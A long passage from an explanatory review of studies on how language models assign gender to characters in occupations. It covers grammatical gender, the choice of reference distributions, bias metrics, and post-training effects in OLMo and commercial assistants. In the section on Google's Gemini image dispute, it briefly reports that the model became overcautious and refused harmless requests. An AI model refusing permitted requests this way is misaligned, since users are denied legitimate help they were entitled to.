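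ProText doesn't include neopronouns, because none of the writers used them. Eight people who do use them read the texts and confirmed that a program could substitute neopronouns for "they" in a later version.

### Job titles with grammatical gender

Most English job titles don't specify gender. In Italian, a male lawyer is an "avvocato" and a female lawyer an "avvocata", and articles, adjectives and participles change to match. There is therefore no simple way to translate "Write a story about a plumber" into Italian, French or German and still let the model choose the plumber's gender.

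Speakers of these languages also traditionally use the masculine form for people in general, which linguists call the generic masculine. A French text about "un plombier" may therefore mean a male plumber or any plumber, and a researcher who counts every masculine noun as a man will count too many men. Even so, *Prompting LLM with gender-inclusive language* refers to numerous psycholinguistic experiments in which supposedly neutral masculine forms led to biased interpretations. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), which examines French output from six models, reports that nobody had previously studied how language models use the generic masculine.

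Bartl and colleagues found out how badly an English method can fail in such a language. They tested BERT on 5,400 sentences in English and their German translations. From a sentence like "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work", they removed "mother" and read off its probability. They then removed "firefighter" as well and read it off again:

association = ln [P(mother | job visible) / P(mother | job hidden)]

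A positive score means the job makes the word more likely. The table gives the average scores for words for women and words for men.

| Jobs | English, women | English, men | German, women | German, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly held by men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Evenly split | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly held by women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |

In English, a typically male job cut the probability of a word for a woman to 44% of its baseline on average, and a typically female job raised it to 165%. In German, all three groups of jobs raised it about eightfold. The German sentence uses "die Feuerwehrfrau" for the firefighter, a form that refers only to a woman, so BERT could predict "Mutter" from the grammar alone. This effect was large enough to hide any association between jobs and gender. The scores for men are lower, probably because the masculine form is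 the default and carries less information about the person.

Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked a model for "he" or "she" in sentences with a descriptive adjective. They left French and Spanish out of that test because adjectives in those languages are marked for gender, which would have given away the answer.

### Cover letters in French and Italian

In *You'll be a nurse, my son!*, Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024) found a way to leave gender open in French. They had models write over 52,000 cover letters in French and over 4,100 in Italian. The conference version, *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs* (2024), describes the method in detail.

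Their prompts named a field instead of a job-holder. One began "Je possède un diplôme de coiffure" ("I have a diploma in hairdressing"), which either a woman or a man could write. The model continued the letter in the first person, where French adjectives and participles reveal the writer's gender ("motivé" for a man, "motivée" for a woman). Using the first person also reduces the problem of the generic masculine, because a woman writing about herself would not normally use the masculine form. A model might still use masculine endings by default if it writes the letter as a template for anyone.

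A program counted the gendered words that describe the writer and labelled each letter masculine or feminine, whichever was more common. It labelled letters without such words as neutral, and letters with equal numbers of masculine and feminine words as ambiguous. The labels were correct for 92.8% of 600 French letters that one of the researchers had checked by hand, and for 96% of 200 Italian ones.

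About half of the French letters came from the prompts that left the gender open, covering 203 fields and six models. Of these letters, 42.1% were masculine, 20.1% feminine, 35% neutral and 2.8% ambiguous. Ducel and colleagues subtract the feminine share from the masculine share to get a gender gap, which is 22 percentage points here. Hairdressing, medical secretarial work and childcare leaned strongly feminine, while masonry, electronics and operating construction machinery leaned strongly masculine.

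The gap was about 1 point for the multilingual model XGLM and about 70 points for Vigogne, which wrote 74% masculine and 4.8% feminine letters. Vigogne was the only one of the six models trained to follow instructions, and it wrote the fewest defective letters. All six models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current assistants, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

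In Italian, 50% of the letters were masculine and 6.1% feminine, and none of the 55 fields leaned feminine. Most of the letters in this comparison that had a clear gender came from one model, Cerbero, and the fields differed from the French ones. XGLM wrote in both languages, and its gender gap was 14 points in Italian and 1 in French. XGLM's results are better evidence that the language matters, although the different fields may explain part of the difference.

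For the other half of the French letters, the prompt indicated the writer's gender through the spelling of "diplômé" (graduate). Two of the spellings were inclusive, combining the masculine and feminine endings.

| Spelling in the prompt | Masculine letters | Feminine letters | Neutral | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diplômé (masculine) | 60.2% | 7.9% | 29.8% | 2.1% |
| diplômée (feminine) | 13.6% | 50.9% | 30.8% | 4.6% |
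| diplômé(e) | 33.4% | 10.5% | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| diplômé·e | 36.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% | 2.9% |

Ducel and colleagues count a letter as misgendering the writer if its gender is ambiguous or doesn't match the writer's. By this measure, the models misgendered 18% of the women and 10% of the men. The rate was 52% for women in construction machinery and zero for women in childcare. The inclusive spellings produced more neutral letters, but masculine letters still outnumbered feminine ones by more than two to one.

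The program detects grammatical endings, which Ducel and colleagues acknowledge may not fully reflect a person's identity. They think it reasonable to assume that most people who use feminine endings identify with a gender close to the feminine, and that readers would see them that way. They also mention that some non-binary writers alternate between masculine and feminine endings. Some ambiguous letters might therefore accurately depict such writers, but the program can't distinguish these from letters in which the model mixed the endings by mistake.

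### Misgendering in *Job Unfair*

Casula and colleagues also gave their models prompts with 813 Italian job titles, which allows a direct comparison with English. In Italian, the job title shows the gender, as in "avvocato", "avvocata" and the neutral "avvocat*", where an asterisk replaces the ending. Two people labelled an equal number of completions for each model and gender, and noted whether the model had changed the person's gender.

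The models misgendered the person in 0.33% of the English texts and 36.6% of the Italian ones. They never misgendered a man in either language. Since a third of the prompts were masculine, the Italian errors affected about 55% of the feminine and neutral texts. In most of these errors, the model wrote about the person as a man.

Some of the Italian errors may reflect unfamiliar spelling more than gender bias. "Avvocat*" is probably much rarer in training data than "avvocato", and Italian has no established neutral ending that a model could use in the rest of the text. But the models also had trouble with feminine titles, which are ordinary Italian. They mistook the title for an object, an abstract entity or the profession as a whole in 28% of the feminine texts and 27% of the neutral ones, compared with 8% of the masculine ones. One cause is that many feminine titles end in "-trice", which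 also appears in the names of machines, such as "lavatrice" (washing machine). Casula and colleagues add that some feminine titles are still uncommon in Italian, despite official efforts to promote them.

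## Which gender distribution counts as unbiased

Labelling a model's stories shows what share of its plumbers are women. Whether that share is biased depends on the reference distribution it is compared with. Researchers use five: equal shares, workforce shares, people's ratings of how male or female a job seems, human-written text, and the model's own training data.

The choice of distribution can reverse the result. Suppose a model writes 45% of its clock repairers as women, in a country where 20% of clock repairers are women. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

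| Reference distribution | Women's share | The model's 45% is |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 5 points too low |
| Workforce | 20% | 25 points too high |
| People's ratings | 10% | 35 points too high |
| Human-written stories | 15% | 30 points too high |
| Training data | 30% | 15 points too high |

Given the same stories, a researcher who prefers equal shares would report that the model under-represents women, while one who prefers any of the other four standards would report that it over-represents them. The two researchers would also give the developer opposite advice, because raising the share of women from 45% to 50% removes the bias by the first standard and increases it by the others.

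### The case for each reference

An equal split between women and men requires no workforce data and can be used as the standard in every country. There is a good argument for it, since women and men can both do these jobs and an invented character has no real gender for the model to get wrong. Girls and boys would also both see people like themselves in every job. The main objection, raised earlier about the model that wrote 95% of its engineers as women, is that the stories would hide how rare women are in some jobs.

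Workforce shares come from public statistics, so neither the researcher nor the developer chooses them. But the shares partly reflect past and present discrimination, and a model that matched them would repeat the pattern.

Ratings measure the stereotype itself. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a 2003 study that used a scale from 1 to 7, and converted each rating into a percentage:

male association = (rating − 1) / 6

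A rating of 6.4 becomes 90% male, or 10% female, as with the clock repairers. If a model's shares are closer to the ratings than to the workforce, it has probably picked up what people believe about jobs rather than who does them. Ratings are therefore useful for detecting stereotypes but a poor target, since few people would want a model to match a stereotype. The conversion is also questionable, because someone who gives a job a 7 may mean that it seems very masculine, not that no women do it.

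*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by asking people which gender most often does a job in their country. The survey covered 12 jobs and 10 household activities, with 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. A survey can cover places without good statistics, and the researchers found no comparable official figures for Kenya or Nigeria. However, they recruited through Facebook advertisements, which tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people, and only 30 respondents were American.

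Human-written text is the natural comparison if the worry is that models are replacing human writers, since readers may be no worse off with a chatbot's stories than with the novels and films they had before. But those novels and films may be heavily biased themselves. Kazemi and colleagues cite one study in which men made up 80.5% of working characters in US film and television, and another in which women made up only 15.7% of the doctors in films from several countries. A model could match these figures and still show a far smaller share of female doctors than American hospitals have. Dhamala and colleagues gave a similar warning about the Wikipedia sentences in BOLD.

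Comparing a model's output with its training data helps to show where a bias came from. If 30% of the clock repairers in the data are women, but 45% of the clock repairers the model writes about are, something in the training process raised the share. But matching the training data doesn't justify the output, and outsiders usually can't inspect the data of commercial models.

Even with open data, whether the data appear to lean male or female depends on what the researcher counts. Gadhia and colleagues found 7.7% more female than male words in the 2.1 million examples that the Allen Institute used for the first stage of OLMo 3's post-training, so about 52% of the gendered words were female. But where the same examples mentioned the 15 occupations in the study, the workers were mostly men.

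Researchers haven't settled on one of these references. Doan and colleagues say there is no clear agreement on which definition of fairness to apply where. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* scores the same outputs against both an equal gender split and the gender shares of the US workforce, and accepts either as fair depending on how people use the model. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a training method that can target either.

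### How many women, and in which jobs

Test scores often don't separate how many women the model writes about overall (the level) from which professions get more women than others (the order).

Chen and colleagues measured the level with an average signed deviation:

average signed deviation = (1/n) × Σ (model's share − reference share)

Here n is the number of professions. Chen and colleagues used men's shares, so their negative scores mean too many women. The examples below use women's shares, so a positive score means too many women.

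For the order, they used a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of professions and checks whether the model and the reference agree on which of the two has the larger share of women:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

This simple version assumes that no two professions have the same share. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

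Two invented models show how differently these measures behave:

| | Workforce | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Chefs | 25% | 50% | 55% |
| Teachers | 55% | 80% | 25% |
| Nurses | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Average signed deviation | | +25 points | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0 |

Model A adds 25 points to every profession. Its tau is still 1, because a uniform shift doesn't change the order. Model B is 30 points too high for carpenters and chefs and 30 points too low for teachers and nurses. These errors cancel out, so its average deviation is zero even though it is wrong about every job. Of the six pairs of professions, three are in the same order as in the workforce and three are reversed, which gives a tau of 0.

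The average signed deviation is the model's average share minus the reference's average share, so shuffling the workforce figures among the professions would not change it. In Chen and colleagues' results, replacing the workforce with the ratings changes all ten models' scores by the same 5.4 points, the difference between the two references' averages. The score therefore can't show whether a model resembles the workforce or the stereotype more closely from one profession to the next.

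Tau has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of the differences. A model with 49% women among carpenters, 50% among chefs, 51% among teachers and 52% among nurses would also get a perfect 1, even though it treats the four jobs almost identically. Tau also can't compare a model against the equal-shares reference, which puts every profession at 50% and so has no order.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* instead ignores the signs and averages the sizes of the errors, which gives Model A a score of 25 points and Model B 30. Like the average absolute log-ratio, this measure detects both problems but doesn't distinguish between them.

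The same study also fits a straight line to the results:

model's share = intercept + slope × workforce share

Regressing a model's share of women in each job on the workforce's share gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 if the model matches the workforce, and a slope of 0 if it gives every job the same share of women. Model A has an intercept of 25 points and a slope of 1, while Model B has an intercept of 43 points and a slope of −0.1. The intercept and slope together distinguish the models much better than a single average does, and the slope also shows how strongly a model separates women's jobs from men's.

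### Is matching the workforce neutral?

People who favour workforce shares as the standard can argue that they are only asking a model to be accurate. But the researcher still has to choose which country, job category and year to take the shares from.

Most of the tests described so far use US figures, but people all over the world use the models. In Kazemi and colleagues' survey, American respondents saw secretaries as mostly women, while Indian respondents saw them as mostly men. Hairdressing seemed strongly female to Americans but close to neutral to Indians. A model that always matched US figures would therefore give Indian users the wrong gender balance for both jobs. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) reduces this problem by testing models of English, French and Norwegian against official figures from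 France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. But it doesn't settle which figures a model should use when someone in Kenya asks in English for a story about a nurse without naming a country.

Official statistics can also be wrong. Across the 12 jobs in Kazemi and colleagues' survey, the correlation between people's answers and official figures was 0.95 in the United States but 0.42 in India. For five formal jobs in India, such as doctor and engineer, it was 0.89. Most of the disagreement was in informal work, where the researchers say labour surveys tend to undercount women. For those jobs, people's answers may be more accurate than the official figures.

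The reference share of women in a job can change by tens of percentage points depending on which official category the job is matched to. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, uses a figure of 46% women for cleaners, which is a weighted average of two US categories, janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). A model that made 40% of its cleaners women would be 6 points below the average, 11 points above the figure for janitors and 49 points below the figure for maids. The image generators in the study showed a smaller share of women than all three figures, so they underrepresented women under any of these references, but the size of the gap depends on which one is used.

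Loose matching may also affect comparisons of order. Chen and colleagues found that tau was 0.03 to 0.12 higher for the ratings than for the workforce in all ten models, and concluded that the models follow perceptions more closely than the labour market. But some of the workforce figures, unlike the ratings, cover several jobs. This could lower a model's agreement with the workforce figures even if the model matched the true share for every job.

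*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) gets its figures less carefully, by having four language models look up the share of men in 75 professions and taking the median of their answers. The answers were fairly close, typically within about 4 points for US figures. But models that rely on the same web pages could all repeat the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

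Even a perfect match would not be neutral in its effects, because readers can take a description of the present as a guide to how things ought to be. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model tuned to local perceptions would also reproduce patterns that the local population may be trying to change. A model tuned to workforce shares would do the same. Gadhia and colleagues call the US figures a reference point, not a target. This seems safer, because a researcher can then report that a model writes about a higher share of female engineers than the workforce has without claiming that the share should be lower.

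### Are equal shares neutral?

The job title has no effect on a character's gender if the share of women is the same for every job, whether that share is 50% or 80%. Treating only 50% as neutral requires a further judgement, that women and men should appear equally often.

In February 2024, a dispute over Google's chatbot Gemini showed the risk of aiming for variety without enough attention to context. Gemini had been able to create images of people for about three weeks. According to Fox Business in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Gemini went viral for historically inaccurate images that showed people of various ethnicities and often downplayed or left out White people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

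Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that requests for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular historical context, should get an accurate response.

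The dispute was mainly about race and images, and it doesn't show that a story about a modern female plumber is inaccurate. Google's stated aim was also looser than equal shares, since one woman among ten football players would count as a range. But equal shares would also be historically inaccurate if a user asked for ten plumbers in London in 1890. A developer has to decide which requests call for historical accuracy, and that decision can't be derived from a general rule of balance.

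*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating groups identically is sometimes a mistake. One of its examples is the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. The paper reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring differences between groups.

They divide tests into three kinds, which also apply to questions about professions:

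- Descriptive tests ask about facts, such as the percentage of plumbers who are women. An answer of 50% would be false.
- Normative tests depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit female plumbers. The researcher has to state the values behind the expected answer.
- Correlation tests look for associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

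"Write a story about a plumber" belongs to the third kind. The prompt doesn't indicate which world the user wants the story to reflect, so no gender distribution is correct. Wang and colleagues left such tasks out of their tests for this reason, though they consider them useful for finding patterns that deserve further study.

For each of eight topics, the tests contain 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 matching questions where it does not. The difference awareness score is the share of the first set for which the model picks the right group. The contextual awareness score is the number of those correct answers divided by that number plus the number of questions in the second set where the model wrongly singles out a group. A model that gets 600 right in the first set and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second scores 600/1,000, or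 0.6, for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, with scores of at least 0.95, seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. The researchers then instructed three of the larger models to avoid bias, which nearly always worsened their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation could switch to answering that neither gender was.

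*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a different explanation for such failures. Models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Consistent with this, ten models did significantly better on four sets of tests when the task was split into two steps, first identifying the differences that matter and then making the decision.

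Equal shares may still be right for stories, but a developer who chooses them is making a value judgement, just like one who chooses workforce shares. For creative requests, Wang and colleagues recommend leaving more of the choice to the user. They point to a translation program that offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. A chatbot could similarly ask which gender the user wants for the plumber in a bedtime story, although many people would find the question tiresome.

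### What US governments have asked for

In July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It describes diversity, equity and inclusion policies as a threat to reliable AI and lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among their effects. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, but it doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

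In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, sent agencies instructions titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies may also ask vendors for the results of their own bias tests (Vought, 2025). Neither Vought nor Trump specified what share of the plumbers a model writes about should be women.

The truth-seeking principle covers requests for facts or analysis, so it would apply to a question about how many plumbers are women but probably not to a story about a plumber. The neutrality principle could be more relevant, because it bars developers from deliberately building ideological judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. An agency might object to a model if its developer had secretly tuned it to write equal numbers of women and men. But the order lets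 vendors comply by disclosing such judgements, for example in the model's specifications, so an openly stated target might be acceptable.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy that would also apply to private companies. The FTC (2026) argued that consumers expect objective and accurate answers, and that a company may be deceiving them if it distorts its model's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that such distortion could include training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups.

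A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers value accuracy, but objected that AI models "are not inherently unbiased" and that efforts to remove unlawful bias are "a feature, not a bug". They thought the FTC had misunderstood how companies make these systems.

The two sides also disagree about state law. The FTC criticised Colorado's AI law for appearing to force companies to alter their models' output to suit the state's ideology. Tech Policy Press notes that the original law, which Colorado has since repealed and replaced, required protections against algorithmic discrimination but didn't expressly require ideological bias.

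The attorneys general make a strong point that a model's uncorrected output isn't neutral, since it reflects its developers' choice of training data. The FTC's concern about disclosure is also reasonable, because users can't allow for a target they don't know about. A developer could address both points by publishing the gender shares it aims for and the kinds of request they apply to.

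## What the tests have found, from GPT-2 to current models

In early tests, GPT-3 was more likely to use male words than female ones for 83% of occupations, and Chen and colleagues found that 82% of the main characters in stories by GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, were men. In stories by assistants from 2024 and 2025, women are usually the majority, often even in jobs that mostly men do. The ranking of jobs by their share of women has changed much less. Nurses and secretaries are still among the characters most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics are among the least likely.

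### Ten assistants and 106 occupations

Chen and colleagues collected 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations from ten models: two versions of GPT-4o, four versions of Google's Gemini, three of its open model Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.2. All ten had gone through post-training.

Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of a model's main characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the occupations, while men made up that much in only five. The models wrote mostly about women even for jobs that people rate as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer. Men's share of the characters was below their share of the US workforce by an average of 14 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 2 model and 29 points in Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, and the other eight models fell in between.

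Two of the published figures seem to conflict. The median occupation had less than 20% men in every model, so each model must have made more than 80% of the characters women in about half of the occupations. Half would be 53 occupations, but the other published figure is 35.

Both figures can be right if the medians describe each model separately and the 35 describes all ten together, as the paper's wording suggests. Suppose nine models make 95% of their lawyers women and the tenth makes 70%. Lawyers are then above 80% in nine models, but aren't among the occupations that reach 80% in all ten. Pooling the stories of all ten models could also give a lower count, because an occupation with 90% women in six models and 50% in four averages 74%. Either way, the 35 understates how many occupations a typical model fills mostly with women.

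The overall share of men is higher than the median because a minority of jobs stayed heavily male and pulled the average up. Most of these are jobs a person would guess to be male. Kendall's tau between a model's ranking of occupations and people's ratings ranged from 0.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.74 for the smallest Gemma 2. Ignoring ties, the model and the ratings therefore agreed on which of two jobs was more female for 73% to 87% of pairs. Agreement with the workforce was lower, at 67% to 83% of pairs, perhaps partly because the jobs were only loosely matched to official categories.

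Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal, and they tested GPT-2 XL to check this. But GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, is far smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, so the comparison can't separate post-training from everything else that changed in five years. Isolating the effect of post-training would require testing the same model before and after it. As a base model, GPT-2 XL may also have continued the text of the request instead of writing the story.

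### OLMo 3 after each stage of training

Gadhia and colleagues made that comparison with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They generated 19,200 narratives about people in 15 occupations, half from prompts that specified the person's gender and half from prompts that didn't. The table shows how the odds of a female character changed when the model had to choose the gender. The last two columns convert the odds for a job where the base model made 30% of the characters women and for one where it made 5%.

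| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a woman, compared with the base model (95% interval) | Share if the base model's was 30% | Share if the base model's was 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) | 50% | 11% |
| After training on better and worse answers | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) | 54% | 13% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) | 57% | 14% |

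To get the 57%, we start with 30 women for every 70 men, or odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 3.14 gives 1.35, or 57 women for every 43 men.

Most of the change appears after the first stage. The intervals for the three stages overlap so much that the later two may have added little or nothing.

The differences between jobs remained very large. In the combined results for all four versions of the model, if half the artists were women, so were 88% of nurses, 52% of doctors, 19% of engineers and less than 2% of mechanics.

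Post-training also can't be the whole explanation, because the base model already wrote about a lot of women. Gadhia and colleagues compared it with the US workforce for the 84 occupations from which they chose their 15, and its share of women was higher than the workforce's in nearly all of them. The prompt mentioned gender and ethnicity, which may have contributed, because text that lists the two together may often come from people who want a diverse cast.

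Some of the first increase could also come from the base model's different prompt.

### When the prompt stated the gender

In the other 9,600 narratives, the researchers compared stories about women with stories about men. One measure was how much the stories in a batch varied in content. A program turned each story into a list of numbers, much like a word embedding, and calculated the average distance between the lists.

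In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations. The first stage of post-training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.99 standard deviations but of stories about women by only 0.27, which made the stories about men more varied by about half a standard deviation. After each of the next two stages, stories about men were still more varied than stories about women, which were no longer clearly more varied than in the base model.

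Post-training also made the stories less positive. By the last stage, tone had fallen by 1.6 standard deviations for men and 1.2 for women. Regard, which measures how favourably a text presents the person, also fell for both, but the drop was clearly smaller for women only after the second stage. Occupation had a larger effect on regard than gender did. The texts presented teachers much more favourably than artists, and artists much more favourably than mechanics.

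When the model chose the gender itself, the men's stories didn't gain more variety than the women's. It is unclear why stating the gender should matter. The word "female" in a prompt may lead a post-trained model to the same few themes each time, such as overcoming prejudice at work, but Gadhia and colleagues didn't examine the themes.

### From the training text to the output

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues traced the associations back to the text a model first learned from. They used OLMo 7B, an older model from the same institute, because its training text is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the job. Female words were more common than male words for only 28 occupations, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

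Researchers had three versions of a language model write more than three million texts, and compared women's share of each occupation in those texts with their share in the training text.

| Source of the texts | Average change in women's share from the training text | Average distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | | 25 points |
| Base model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After training on example answers | +10.5 points | 21 points |
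| After further training on better and worse answers | +27.1 points | 25 points |

The base model exaggerated the shortage of women in its training text. The final version was as far from equal shares as the training text, but mostly with more women than men.

This increase was uneven. In architecture and engineering, women's share rose from about 19% in the training text to about 70% in the final version's output. In construction it rose by 10 percentage points, and in installation and repair by 7. Post-training therefore widened the gap between manual jobs and engineering, although both had started strongly male.

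Thaler and colleagues also had to prompt the base model differently. It completed openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the other two versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". A request for a specific person may produce more women regardless of training. The researchers also discarded all texts that contained words for both genders or for neither, and one kind of prompt could easily produce more such texts than the other.

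However, the two post-trained versions were given identical prompts, and women's share was nearly 17 points higher in the second. This is the best evidence from either study that post-training itself can raise that share. The evidence concerns the stage that uses pairs of answers, and the effect of that stage in OLMo 3 is uncertain.

### Why post-training might add women

Chen and colleagues think developers may have overcorrected for the shortage of women in older text. This is plausible for commercial assistants, but outsiders can't check it without the training data. The data for the OLMo models are public, and they don't contain an obvious surplus of women in male jobs.

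In the example answers for OLMo 7B, 61% of the gendered words that occurred with occupations were male. This is more balanced than the original training text, so it could explain a move towards equal shares, but not a move past them to a female majority.

Training on pairs of answers makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, so the gender balance of the better answers matters less than how it differs from that of the worse ones. In the data for OLMo 7B, both sets contained more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was 12.8% in the better answers and 20.4% in the worse ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid the more stereotypical answers. If it learned from thousands of comparisons to write about fewer men, nothing in the method would keep the share of men from falling below half.

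This remains a guess, because the researchers didn't retrain the model on pairs with equal numbers of women and men to see whether the effect disappeared.

For OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues concluded that the 7.7% surplus of female words in the example answers was too small to explain the results. But the surplus isn't directly comparable to the odds ratio, because it compares women with men in the data, while the odds ratio compares the trained model with the base model. If the base model made 30% of the characters in some job women and training moved that share to the data's 52%, the odds would rise by a factor of 2.5, close to the 2.31 they measured.

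The stronger objection is that the workers in those examples were mostly men. A model that learned about jobs from them should have shifted toward writing about men, at least for jobs where it already wrote about many women.

OLMo's tendency to favour female characters may instead come from other assistants. Developers often use text or judgements from existing models in post-training, and the preference pairs for OLMo 7B relied on such judgements. An assistant that favours female characters could pass this on through its general style of storytelling, even if the data did not contain many more female words than male ones. None of these studies tests this explanation, and it would not explain how the first assistant came to favour female characters.

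### Tests that found more men

In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, Talukdar and Salmani (2026) had GPT-3.5 write 360 short "day in the life" stories about people in nine professions. They ran the same prompt through internet connections in Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh, and read every story themselves. The main character was a man in 188 stories and a woman in 172.

| Profession | Women among 40 characters |
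|---|---|
| Construction worker | 2 |
| Civil engineer | 9 |
| Cardiologist | 13 |
| Doctor | 13 |
| Maths teacher | 20 |
| Biomedical engineer | 21 |
| Biology teacher | 24 |
| Gynaecologist | 34 |
| Nurse | 36 |

The order is again familiar, but women are a minority, at 48% of the characters. That is weak evidence of a male lean, since an even-handed model could easily produce it by chance. The figure also depends on which nine professions the researchers chose. Without the construction workers, it would be 53%. The differences between the countries, from 40% women in Canada to 57% in India, could also be due to chance.

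The result for doctors is harder to dismiss, since only a third were women. Although the paper is more recent, GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the result may reflect an earlier generation of assistants. But the model's age is unlikely to be the only reason, because Mickel and colleagues report an increased representation of women in a group of models that includes GPT-3.5, and *Neutrality Bites* cites a study by Spillner in which women were overrepresented in ChatGPT stories even in some male-dominated fields.

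Another possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues' prompt asked for the character's full name, while Talukdar and Salmani's didn't. If an assistant often reuses a few names for fictional characters, and most of them are women's names, asking for a name would produce more women.

Kazemi and colleagues found more men in the output of newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout. Using the same roles as in their survey, they asked the models for scripts and other material for videos, films, podcasts and images in which, for example, "an American person" works as a doctor. The share of men was 51% in English, 50% in Hausa, 62% in Swahili, 72% in Yoruba and 84% in Hindi.

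The English figure is close to balance, far from the large female majorities in the story test. But the calculation counts a script as half male and half female if it has no single main character or the character's gender is unclear, which pulls every result towards 50%. The paper reports the same figure, 51.3%, for American, Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian characters in English. Four separate counts are unlikely to match so closely, so the figure is probably an average over all four nationalities.

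The other languages have their own complications:

- In the published Hindi prompt, the word for "person" is grammatically masculine and takes a masculine verb, which could itself suggest a man.
- Yoruba and Swahili use the same pronoun for women and men, so the labels depend on names and other clues. The people who checked the labels read English translations, where the translator usually has to pick "he" or "she".
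- The published Hausa prompt asks for several Nigerians instead of one, which may have led to more scripts without a single main character.

These figures suggest that the female majority in English stories may not extend to other languages, but they don't establish that using Hindi instead of English raises a model's share of male characters by 33 points.

### Model, prompt or date

The best way to separate these explanations is to look at models that several researchers tested with different tasks, such as GPT-4o. When Chen and colleagues asked it for stories about workers, it wrote mostly about women. In Kotek and colleagues' rewriting test, GPT-4o and a Gemini model chose "he" more often than "she" for people in jobs without a strong stereotype. In the animal stories of *Neutrality Bites*, GPT-4o made 40.2% of the animals masculine and 2.8% feminine, so 93% of those with a gender were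 masculine.

OLMo 3 shows the same contrast. It overstates women's share in most professions, but 78% of its gendered animals were masculine.

These models tend to make characters female when they invent a person with a job, but this tendency can disappear when they edit someone else's text or write about a bear. This fits the idea that post-training changed how models write about human workers in particular. *Neutrality Bites* assumes that developers have paid attention to stories about people in jobs and not to animal stories, which might explain why models still default to male characters in animal stories. But the tasks also differ in length and format, and no one has run all of them on a single model before and after post-training.

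Results also differ between models given the same prompt. In the animal stories, GPT-5.1 used masculine pronouns 65% of the time, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o. We can't tell from this whether GPT-5.1 also writes about more male lawyers and engineers.

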